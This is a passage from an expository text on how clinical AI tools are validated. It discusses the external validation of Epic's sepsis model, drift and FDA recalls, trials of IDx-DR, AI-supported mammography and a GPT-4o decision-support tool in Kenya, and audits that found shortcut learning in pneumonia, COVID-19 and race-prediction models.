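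Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). They used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The following table is based on their published totals.

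| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33% and the positive predictive value 12%, so staff who examined each flagged patient only once would have to examine about eight to find one with sepsis. If they went back every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

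Epic and the Michigan team had used different reference standards. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. A model can predict when doctors will recognise sepsis without helping them find the cases they overlook.

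*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports Epic's reply. The company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, and that their threshold was so low that it suited only a rapid response team willing to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and the model's AUC would have stayed the same.

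Epic also pointed to 183 sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. This is a better argument, because an alert could matter most for these patients. However, they made up about one in 38 of the patients with an alert, and their records can't show whether a busy doctor would have acted on the warning.

In a later University of Michigan study, the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* gives its accuracy as 87% over the whole hospital stay, 62% before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These percentages appear to be AUCs, in which case 53% is close to guessing. The researchers thought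 some of the model's inputs probably reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the first version. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients. Depending on the health system, the second version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and the first had 0.65 to 0.84. The first version's best result was as good as Epic had claimed, and its worst was close to the 2021 finding. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine other hospitals. The first version also did worse there where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, so a hospital could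 not have relied on a single AUC to predict how well it would work for its own patients.

The new version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within 12 hours.

Once doctors can see the alerts, the model may also influence its own reference standard. The research definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which can turn a doubtful case into a recorded one and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues, whose hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new one arrived. Dutta and Tuttle avoided the problem by running the model silently, without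 showing doctors its scores. Their AUCs, 0.89 and 0.86 when they counted each stay once, were within the same range, so this effect probably explains little of the new version's better results.

This history weakens the idea that a simple formula needs less testing, though it does not show that neural networks are unreliable. The first version was much simpler than the retinal network, and it still performed far worse at Michigan than its developer had reported.

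### Watching a model in use

A model that passed its test can become less accurate later, a change known as drift. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, explain that regulators authorise AI devices as "locked" models, whose weights stay the same until the company updates them. Meanwhile, the hospital's patients and equipment keep changing.

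Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose when COVID-19 arrived, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue* puts the increase at 43%. Many of the new patients were gravely ill, so the increase doesn't prove that the sepsis model had become less accurate. But staff at already strained hospitals had to deal with the extra alerts whether or not they were correct.

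A diagnostic model can still perform well on different equipment. In the Parkinson's review, one brain-imaging model had an AUC of 0.957 at a centre with a different scanner. But the retinal networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested varied more on an unfamiliar type of camera, so a hospital with new equipment has to measure the effect itself.

Tracking a system's accuracy over time is fairly easy for sepsis, because the record usually shows within days whether a patient met the criteria. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study, which lasted more than five months, and found no drift. With about 240 cases a week, they could have detected a large drop quickly. But a cancer that a network misses today may go undetected for a year or more, and until then the hospital has to rely on indirect signs.

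Suppose the hospital in the running example gives the reference test only to patients whom the network flags. The network used to flag 180 of every 1,000 patients, and half of them had the disease. Now it flags 150, of whom 60 have the disease. A new scanner may have reduced the network's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, in which case it misses 40 patients with the disease in every 1,000 patients. Or the disease may have become less common. If its prevalence had fallen from 10% to about 6% and the network were as accurate as before, it would flag about 150 patients, about 56 of them with the disease, and miss only 6. The hospital could hardly tell which had happened from the flagged patients alone.

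Giving the reference test to a random sample of the patients whom the network cleared could show whether the scanner is to blame or the disease has become rarer. Among 200 of them, about nine should have the disease if the scanner is to blame, but only one or two if the disease has become rarer. However, 200 people who seem healthy would have to undergo the test, which is easier to justify for a second photograph than for a biopsy. Kourounis and colleagues say that regulators have not yet settled what monitoring they expect after release.

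### Recalls and missing evidence

A fault found in a device on the US market may lead to an adverse-event report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, from software that reads scans to a few implants, that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of these recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation.

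Ren and colleagues also recorded whether the public documents for each device reported a clinical study of its performance.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Share of all devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 56% | 13 (2.6%) |
| None conducted | 218 | 24% | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 20% | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a reported study had almost three times the recall rate of the others. After the team adjusted for other differences between devices, the link was weaker and quite uncertain. The estimated recall rate for devices with no study information was 1.39 times that of devices with a study (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52). Devices that combined software with hardware had a much higher recall rate than software alone, perhaps because they have more parts that can fail.

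Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a stronger association in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They searched the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, counting repeat recalls of the same device. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with an interval of 1.6 to 4.7. Neither study can show that testing would have prevented the recalls, because a company that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways.

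The low recall rate is not good evidence that the devices that were not recalled are accurate. Ren and colleagues found no problem reports in the FDA's database and no safety notices in 18 European countries for 826 of the 903 devices. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, about half of all the recalled devices. A wrong diagnosis is particularly easy to overlook. If a network misses an early tumour on a scan, a doctor who finds the tumour two years later may have no reason to suspect the software.

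The studies that companies do report are often limited. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that most used past records and only 2% were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women, and about a quarter gave results by age.

### Correct alerts and healthier patients

The number of listed devices keeps growing. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the most recent count in its title, and 78% of those devices are for radiology. Companies can sell a device without showing that it improves patients' health, and a test on patient records can't show this.

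In the four health systems of the 2026 study, the new sepsis model's correct alerts typically came between two and ten hours before patients met the criteria for sepsis, which is enough time to start treatment. But an alert helps only if a doctor acts on it and the earlier treatment makes a difference. The patients in the records had already received their care, so running the model on their data can't show what an alert would have changed. Wong and colleagues state that they did not design their study to measure effects on outcomes such as deaths.

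According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic has cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the first version of its model to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Deaths are the right outcome to measure, and a model with a modest AUC could still save lives if it made staff more watchful. But deaths can also fall because a hospital hires more nurses or trains its doctors to recognise sepsis sooner. To isolate the effect of the alerts, researchers have to show doctors the alerts for some patients and withhold them for others over the same period.

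## Trials in patient care

In a prospective study, researchers fix the question, the threshold and the standard for success before they start enrolling patients as they come in. They can't quietly drop awkward cases afterwards, and the model has to work with whatever images the staff manage to take. This design measures only accuracy, but does so more reliably.

Researchers measure a model's effect on patients' health with a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or doctors get the model. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference in health too large to be due to chance comes from using the model. This effect includes how doctors respond to the model's output, such as by ignoring it or believing it too readily.

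### An eye test without an eye doctor

IDx-DR examines retinal photographs and decides, with no doctor checking, whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it at ten US primary care practices on 900 people with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The company that makes IDx-DR, founded by Abràmoff, paid for the study. As a safeguard, an outside contractor locked the software before the study began and kept the company away from the results until the data were final.

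Practice staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the pictures, they could try again. After three failed attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and could try three more times. Certified photographers then took another set that covered more than twice the area of retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded those photographs without seeing the system's answers. The reference standard therefore drew on information that the system didn't have, which made the test harder than if experts had graded the same photographs.

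The team set its targets in advance, with advice from the FDA. To succeed, the study had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and the team set higher goals of 85% and 82.5% for the point estimates. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease. The official estimate of sensitivity, from a statistical model, was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the team recruited partway through. The interval for specificity lies entirely above the 82.5% goal, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the study ruled out a sensitivity of 75% but not one of 83%.

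An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop of about ten points and attributed it to the stricter reference standard, the less experienced photographers and the enrolment of unselected patients.

The system produced no result for 33 of the 852 patients who had a reference grading, because their images were too poor. Ten of the 33 had the disease. Referring all 33 to a specialist would give a sensitivity of 88.0% and a specificity of 86.3%. Another 40 patients had no complete reference grading. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that even if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the minimum.

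IDx-DR is partly interpretable by design. It has separate detectors for microaneurysms, hemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another trained program combines their outputs into a single result. But the study did not test whether knowing about those lesions helps anyone. Practice staff never saw the system's diagnoses, so nobody could act on or disagree with them. Based partly on this study, the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 as the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to work without a clinician interpreting the image.

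### IDx-DR after authorisation

The share of patients who get a result depends heavily on how a clinic takes the photographs. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the system on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital. They did not widen patients' pupils or retake pictures the software had rejected. Staff couldn't obtain pictures of 92 patients, and the software rejected those of another 228, so 37% of patients got no result, compared with 4% of those with a reference grading in the American study. The German patients without a result were on average about 15 years older than the others, and older people tend to have smaller pupils and cloudier lenses. Practice also mattered. One medical student's share of unusable pictures fell from 47% on the first day to none on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than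 six months.

Among the German patients who did get a result, the system detected 94% of severe disease. It gave the same grade as an eye doctor's examination in only 54% of cases and a more severe grade in 41%. Grading too high is safer than grading too low, but it sends people to specialists unnecessarily. The comparison is less precise than the American one because a single doctor examined each patient, and doctors often disagree about the milder grades. The choice of grading scale alone can change the result greatly. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI for retinopathy, describes a test in Dutch diabetes care where the sensitivity of IDx-DR was 91% under one set of criteria and 68% under another.

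None of these figures measure whether more patients get treatment in time. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, the share of diabetic patients who had their yearly eye test rose 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that adopted the system than at other clinics, according to Optometry Times' *Study explores use of autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease*. Abràmoff co-authored that study too. The clinics were not randomly assigned to adopt the system, and those that did may already have been trying harder to get patients tested.

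A small randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, addresses that problem, but its two groups are hard to compare. In the AI group, 16 of the 25 young people whom the system flagged (64%) went on to see an eye specialist, compared with 22% of the control group, which had no AI test. The 64% had just learned that they might have eye disease, while most of the 22% had no such reason to go. The comparison shows that a positive result gets people to a specialist, but it is weaker evidence for the AI itself than the two percentages suggest. Galindez, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, found that 29.8% of patients with a positive result at a New Orleans hospital still missed their specialist appointment.

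### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether one would be enough for most women if an AI system picked out the riskier examinations. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. A Swedish cancer charity, the country's regional cancer centres and the government paid for the trial.

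The system was Transpara, a neural network that scores each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists also had the score, which shows how suspicious the network rated the whole examination, and the system's marks on suspicious areas. Neither shows why the network found something suspicious, but a radiologist can look at a marked area and judge it herself, which she could not do with a score alone.

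Among the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

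Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. Goh, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, reviewed 20 publications and found that evaluations had mostly measured the AI's performance rather than what happened to patients. One of those publications recommended counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear mammogram and the next screening. Radiologists may have missed these cancers, or they may have grown quickly after the mammogram. An AI system that found only harmless cancers would not change the number of interval cancers.

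Researchers had already tried to estimate the effect on interval cancers from records. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on earlier mammograms from 429 women who had developed an interval cancer. Such a study can show that the system would have marked the right spot, but not that a radiologist would have called the woman back because of it. Lång later led the MASAI trial, whose main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

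| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had to define "much worse" beforehand, and they chose a 20% rise in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed non-inferiority because the upper end of that interval was below 20%.

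The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the 12% as a reduction. The results are also compatible with a small amount of harm. A rise of 18% would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Statistical methods cannot settle whether that risk is worth taking to save almost half of radiologists' reading time, but a health service might accept it, particularly if it is short of radiologists.

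The higher sensitivity is better evidence of an improvement (p = 0.031), but some of the gain may reflect overdiagnosis. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had found its 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but had as many interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from additional cancers found at screening, some of which might have been harmless. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a particular worry. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die, because measuring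 that takes many more years and probably many more women.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers provide much of the primary care in Kenya. They have a three-year diploma and often no senior doctor to consult. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of them a tool called AI Consult. It uses GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI, to check the officer's notes during the visit. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice and red for a possible serious error.

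One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had alerted her to a child's illness she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such stories can't show whether the tool helps overall, because they leave out patients for whom an alert made no difference or a wrong alert wasted time.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured the overall effect in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised the 103 officers rather than the patients, because an officer who used the tool for only some patients would apply what she had learned from it to the others. Three of the authors worked for Penda. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research supported the British researchers, according to the University of Birmingham's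 *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. Comparing officers within the same clinic is fairer, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment needs a second trial to confirm it.

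The officers' notes improved. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group. This is limited evidence of better care, because the tool checks notes and the experts were grading notes. Prompting an officer to write down a symptom improves the record whether or not she treats the patient differently. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, and officers with the tool identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes.

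Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study that relies less on notes. At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing whether they were written before or after the feedback. Laboratory tests provided a further check for common conditions.

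In Kenya, the experts also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the tool's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts judged the officer's decision whether to follow it unjustified in 72%. Perhaps the tool would have prevented more treatment failures if officers had followed it more often, but the trial can't show that. Most of the patients had infections, many of which probably clear up within two weeks even after a wrong diagnosis, so there were also fewer failures for better advice to prevent.

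### New versions and rare patients

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, two radiologists would therefore look at more of the cancers. However, a radiologist who reads the remaining examinations alone might relax if she knows that they contain even fewer cancers, and the Norwegian comparison can't rule this out. Language models change even faster, and GPT-4o was already two years old when the Kenyan results appeared.

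Hospitals cannot repeat a trial of 100,000 women for every update, but they can test each new version on stored examinations and assume that the trial's result still applies if the scores are similar or better. This assumption is reasonable for a small change, but much less so for a new way of working, such as the one in ScreenTrustCAD, another breast screening study. In that study, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as a third reader.

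Even a large trial contains few of the patients who matter most for safety. IDx-DR detected all 16 patients with the most advanced retinopathy, but a system that misses one such patient in ten could plausibly do the same. It detected 16 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina, giving a confidence interval for sensitivity of 60% to 97%. Only 12 of the 819 patients in the main analysis were Asian. The study found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but with so few patients it could have missed a large one. Some faults will be discovered only after release, through monitoring or a recall.

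### Objections to trials of medical AI

In *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021), the philosophers Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote welcomed the calls for more and better trials, but argued that testing AI this way raises methodological problems that researchers had hardly discussed. The Swedish and Kenyan trials show how such problems arise.

In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep doctors and patients from knowing who is getting the drug, but in a trial of diagnostic software, a radiologist can see whether there are marks on her screen. She may look harder because she wants to beat the software, or less carefully because she relies on it, and either would change the result. Researchers could give the control group a sham system that makes random marks, but these might distract the radiologists and make the real system look better than it is.

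Doctors' behaviour also changes as they get used to a system, whereas a drug's chemical action does not depend on how long they have prescribed it. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for 12 weeks. After three years, officers might follow the red alerts without thinking, or they might have stopped reading them.

A trial of a whole system also can't show which part of it worked. In MASAI, the AI group got the sorting, the scores and the marks together. Radiologists may have found the additional cancers because of the marks, or because they paid closer attention to examinations with a score of 10. To find out whether the marks helped, researchers would need another group of women whose radiologists saw the scores but no marks. Likewise, when a company adds an explanation to its product, a successful trial of the product is not evidence that the explanation helped.

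The reply to these objections is that only trials measure a system's benefit, which is consistent with London's call for trials before hospitals adopt one. Tests on records and comparisons between clinics, like the one at Johns Hopkins, cannot isolate the effect of using the software. The objections are best treated as reasons to add groups, follow doctors for longer and repeat the trial elsewhere. They also limit what a hospital can conclude from a trial in which other doctors used an older version of the software.

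### Reporting standards

A hospital can judge whether a trial applies to it only if the published report describes what the researchers tested. CONSORT is a widely used checklist of what trial reports should contain. In 2020, Xiaoxuan Liu, Alastair Denniston and colleagues published CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items for trials of AI.

Researchers should report the software version, how they obtained its input data, and how they handled poor or missing data. They should also describe the skills users needed, the system's output, and how that output contributed to decisions. They should report any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they did none. With these details, a clinic that never dilates pupils could see from a report on IDx-DR that the published 96% rate of usable images depended on giving dilating eye drops to nearly a quarter of patients.

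CONSORT-AI is a reporting standard, so a trial can satisfy every item and still be too small or too short, or measure the wrong outcome. Researchers who report that they did not analyse errors still meet the standard. For the model's outputs, they have to report only what users saw and what they did with it, not why the model gave a particular output.

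## Audits of the factors that models use

Trials and tests on records measure how well a model performs. To find out which factors produce its outputs, researchers have to audit it. They may read its formula, if it has a readable one, or change the input and see how the output changes. Audits have found models that scored well by relying on factors that could mislead doctors who acted on the result.

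### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared machine learning methods for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use them on patients because of a pattern in a different model, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

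A model that produced readable rules learned from patient records that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, they would have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

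The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the pattern too, because it was trained on similar records, but they did not observe the pattern in the network. The 2015 paper calls this inference certain, while Caruana (2017) wrote in slides that the network "probably" had learned it. People often retell the case as a discovery about the network, as London (2019) does. The inference is plausible, since a logistic regression model also learned that asthma lowered risk. But the team could have checked it by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in some patients' records and comparing the network's outputs.

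The researchers knew several ways to correct how the network handled asthma, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received extra care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on one of the old data sets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. The model adds up separate contributions:

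risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + … + terms for ten pairs of factors

Each f is a curve or a step that people can plot and inspect. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843. Its plots showed the asthma pattern again, and a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. A conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the team believed the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which the readable rules had missed. This was also an inference, but it shows why the team had worried about unknown problems.

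Ordinary statistics would not have exposed the asthma problem. The patients with asthma in the test set had also received intensive care, so a low predicted risk would have matched their low death rate. Testing the model only on patients with asthma would have given the same reassuring result, as would testing it at any other hospital with the same admission policy.

London replies that the prediction was "actuarially correct" because patients with asthma who receive standard care are less likely to die than some other patients. The prediction is wrong only if doctors use it for another purpose, such as deciding who needs that care. He adds that every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment, and that a model with detailed treatment records could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He thinks the case supports his rule of limiting each model to tasks it has been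 tested on.

London is right about what the prediction meant, but the project's goal was to use it for admission decisions, and its records could not test that use. London's rule would have required a trial of the model first, during which some patients with asthma might have been sent home. Because the rule was readable, the problem could be spotted before anyone was at risk, but the rule did not show how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it using expert judgement, but the same records can't show whether the new value is right.

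### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

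A network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. On the Indiana images it was 0.815.

The combined figure was higher because knowing the hospital was enough to rank most pairs of images correctly. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. In about 73% of pairs, therefore, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, and the program ranks them correctly. In another 25%, both images are from the same hospital, and these ties count as half:

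0.73 + 0.25 / 2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for such a program.

Researchers trained a separate network to test whether it could recognise the hospital from the image alone. It correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heat maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

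This showed that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the team drew sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varying how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The network relied more on the hospital when it was a better predictor of the diagnosis. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the trained network had an AUC of 0.739 in the internal test and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641.

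Ordinary statistics were enough to expose this problem, since calculating the AUC for each hospital separately or testing the network in Indiana would have shown that 0.931 was too high. The extra experiments explained the gap. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

Testing at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues discovered these differences only when they looked through the images.

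### COVID-19 and collapsed lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. They often had to take images of patients with and without COVID-19 from different collections. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most published models used a comparison collection of children aged one to five. A network could score well on such data by telling children from adults. The team warned that such differences might have inflated the published accuracy.

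Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee audited COVID-19 models in 2021 and gave their conclusion in the title of their article, *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. If a model's COVID-19 and healthy X-rays come from two different collections, an internal test cannot expose a shortcut that separates the collections, because the held-out images come from the same two. For example, a model trained on X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and healthy children could rely on age. An external test could expose this if all its patients were adults, but not if its healthy patients also came from a collection of children's X-rays.

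Some shortcuts are common to most hospitals. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube through the chest wall to drain the air. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so a network trained on such images may learn to recognise the tube. Zech and colleagues raised this problem in 2018, and Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined it in 2020. A network that relies on the tube would be least useful in an emergency department, where a patient with a collapsed lung hasn't been treated yet.

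Zech and colleagues warn that a model that detects a collapsed lung by recognizing the chest tube used to treat it might do well in external tests, since doctors elsewhere use the same tubes. A subgroup test could reveal this reliance by measuring sensitivity separately for patients without a tube. Researchers would first have to think of the tube and record which images contain one, because the usual label indicates only whether the lung has collapsed.

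### Race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their scans alone. Radiologists generally believe this is almost impossible. The networks recognised Black patients on chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 in internal tests and 0.96 to 0.98 on other hospitals' images.

The team then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. They tested whether other information about the patients could predict it equally well. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, recorded diseases at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together only 0.65. The networks could still predict race after the team removed the brightest parts of the images, which include bone. In most cases they did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole. They could also predict race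 from images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Heat maps did not identify any region that was consistently important.

As with the hospitals in Zech's study, training a network to recognize race shows only that the images contain that information, not that diagnostic networks use it. Gichoya and colleagues did not measure differences in diagnostic accuracy themselves. They cite earlier work by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. Race recognition is only one possible explanation for the racial difference.

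The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that the predictions did not generalize well to another institution. Its experiments suggested that the networks relied on known differences between the groups of patients.

In this case, ordinary statistics are more useful than looking for the factor that the networks used to predict patients' race. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify that factor, so engineers would not know what to remove from the images. But a hospital that records patients' race can still measure whether a diagnostic network misses more disease in one group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend this kind of check by race, sex and age.

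### Auditing with generated images

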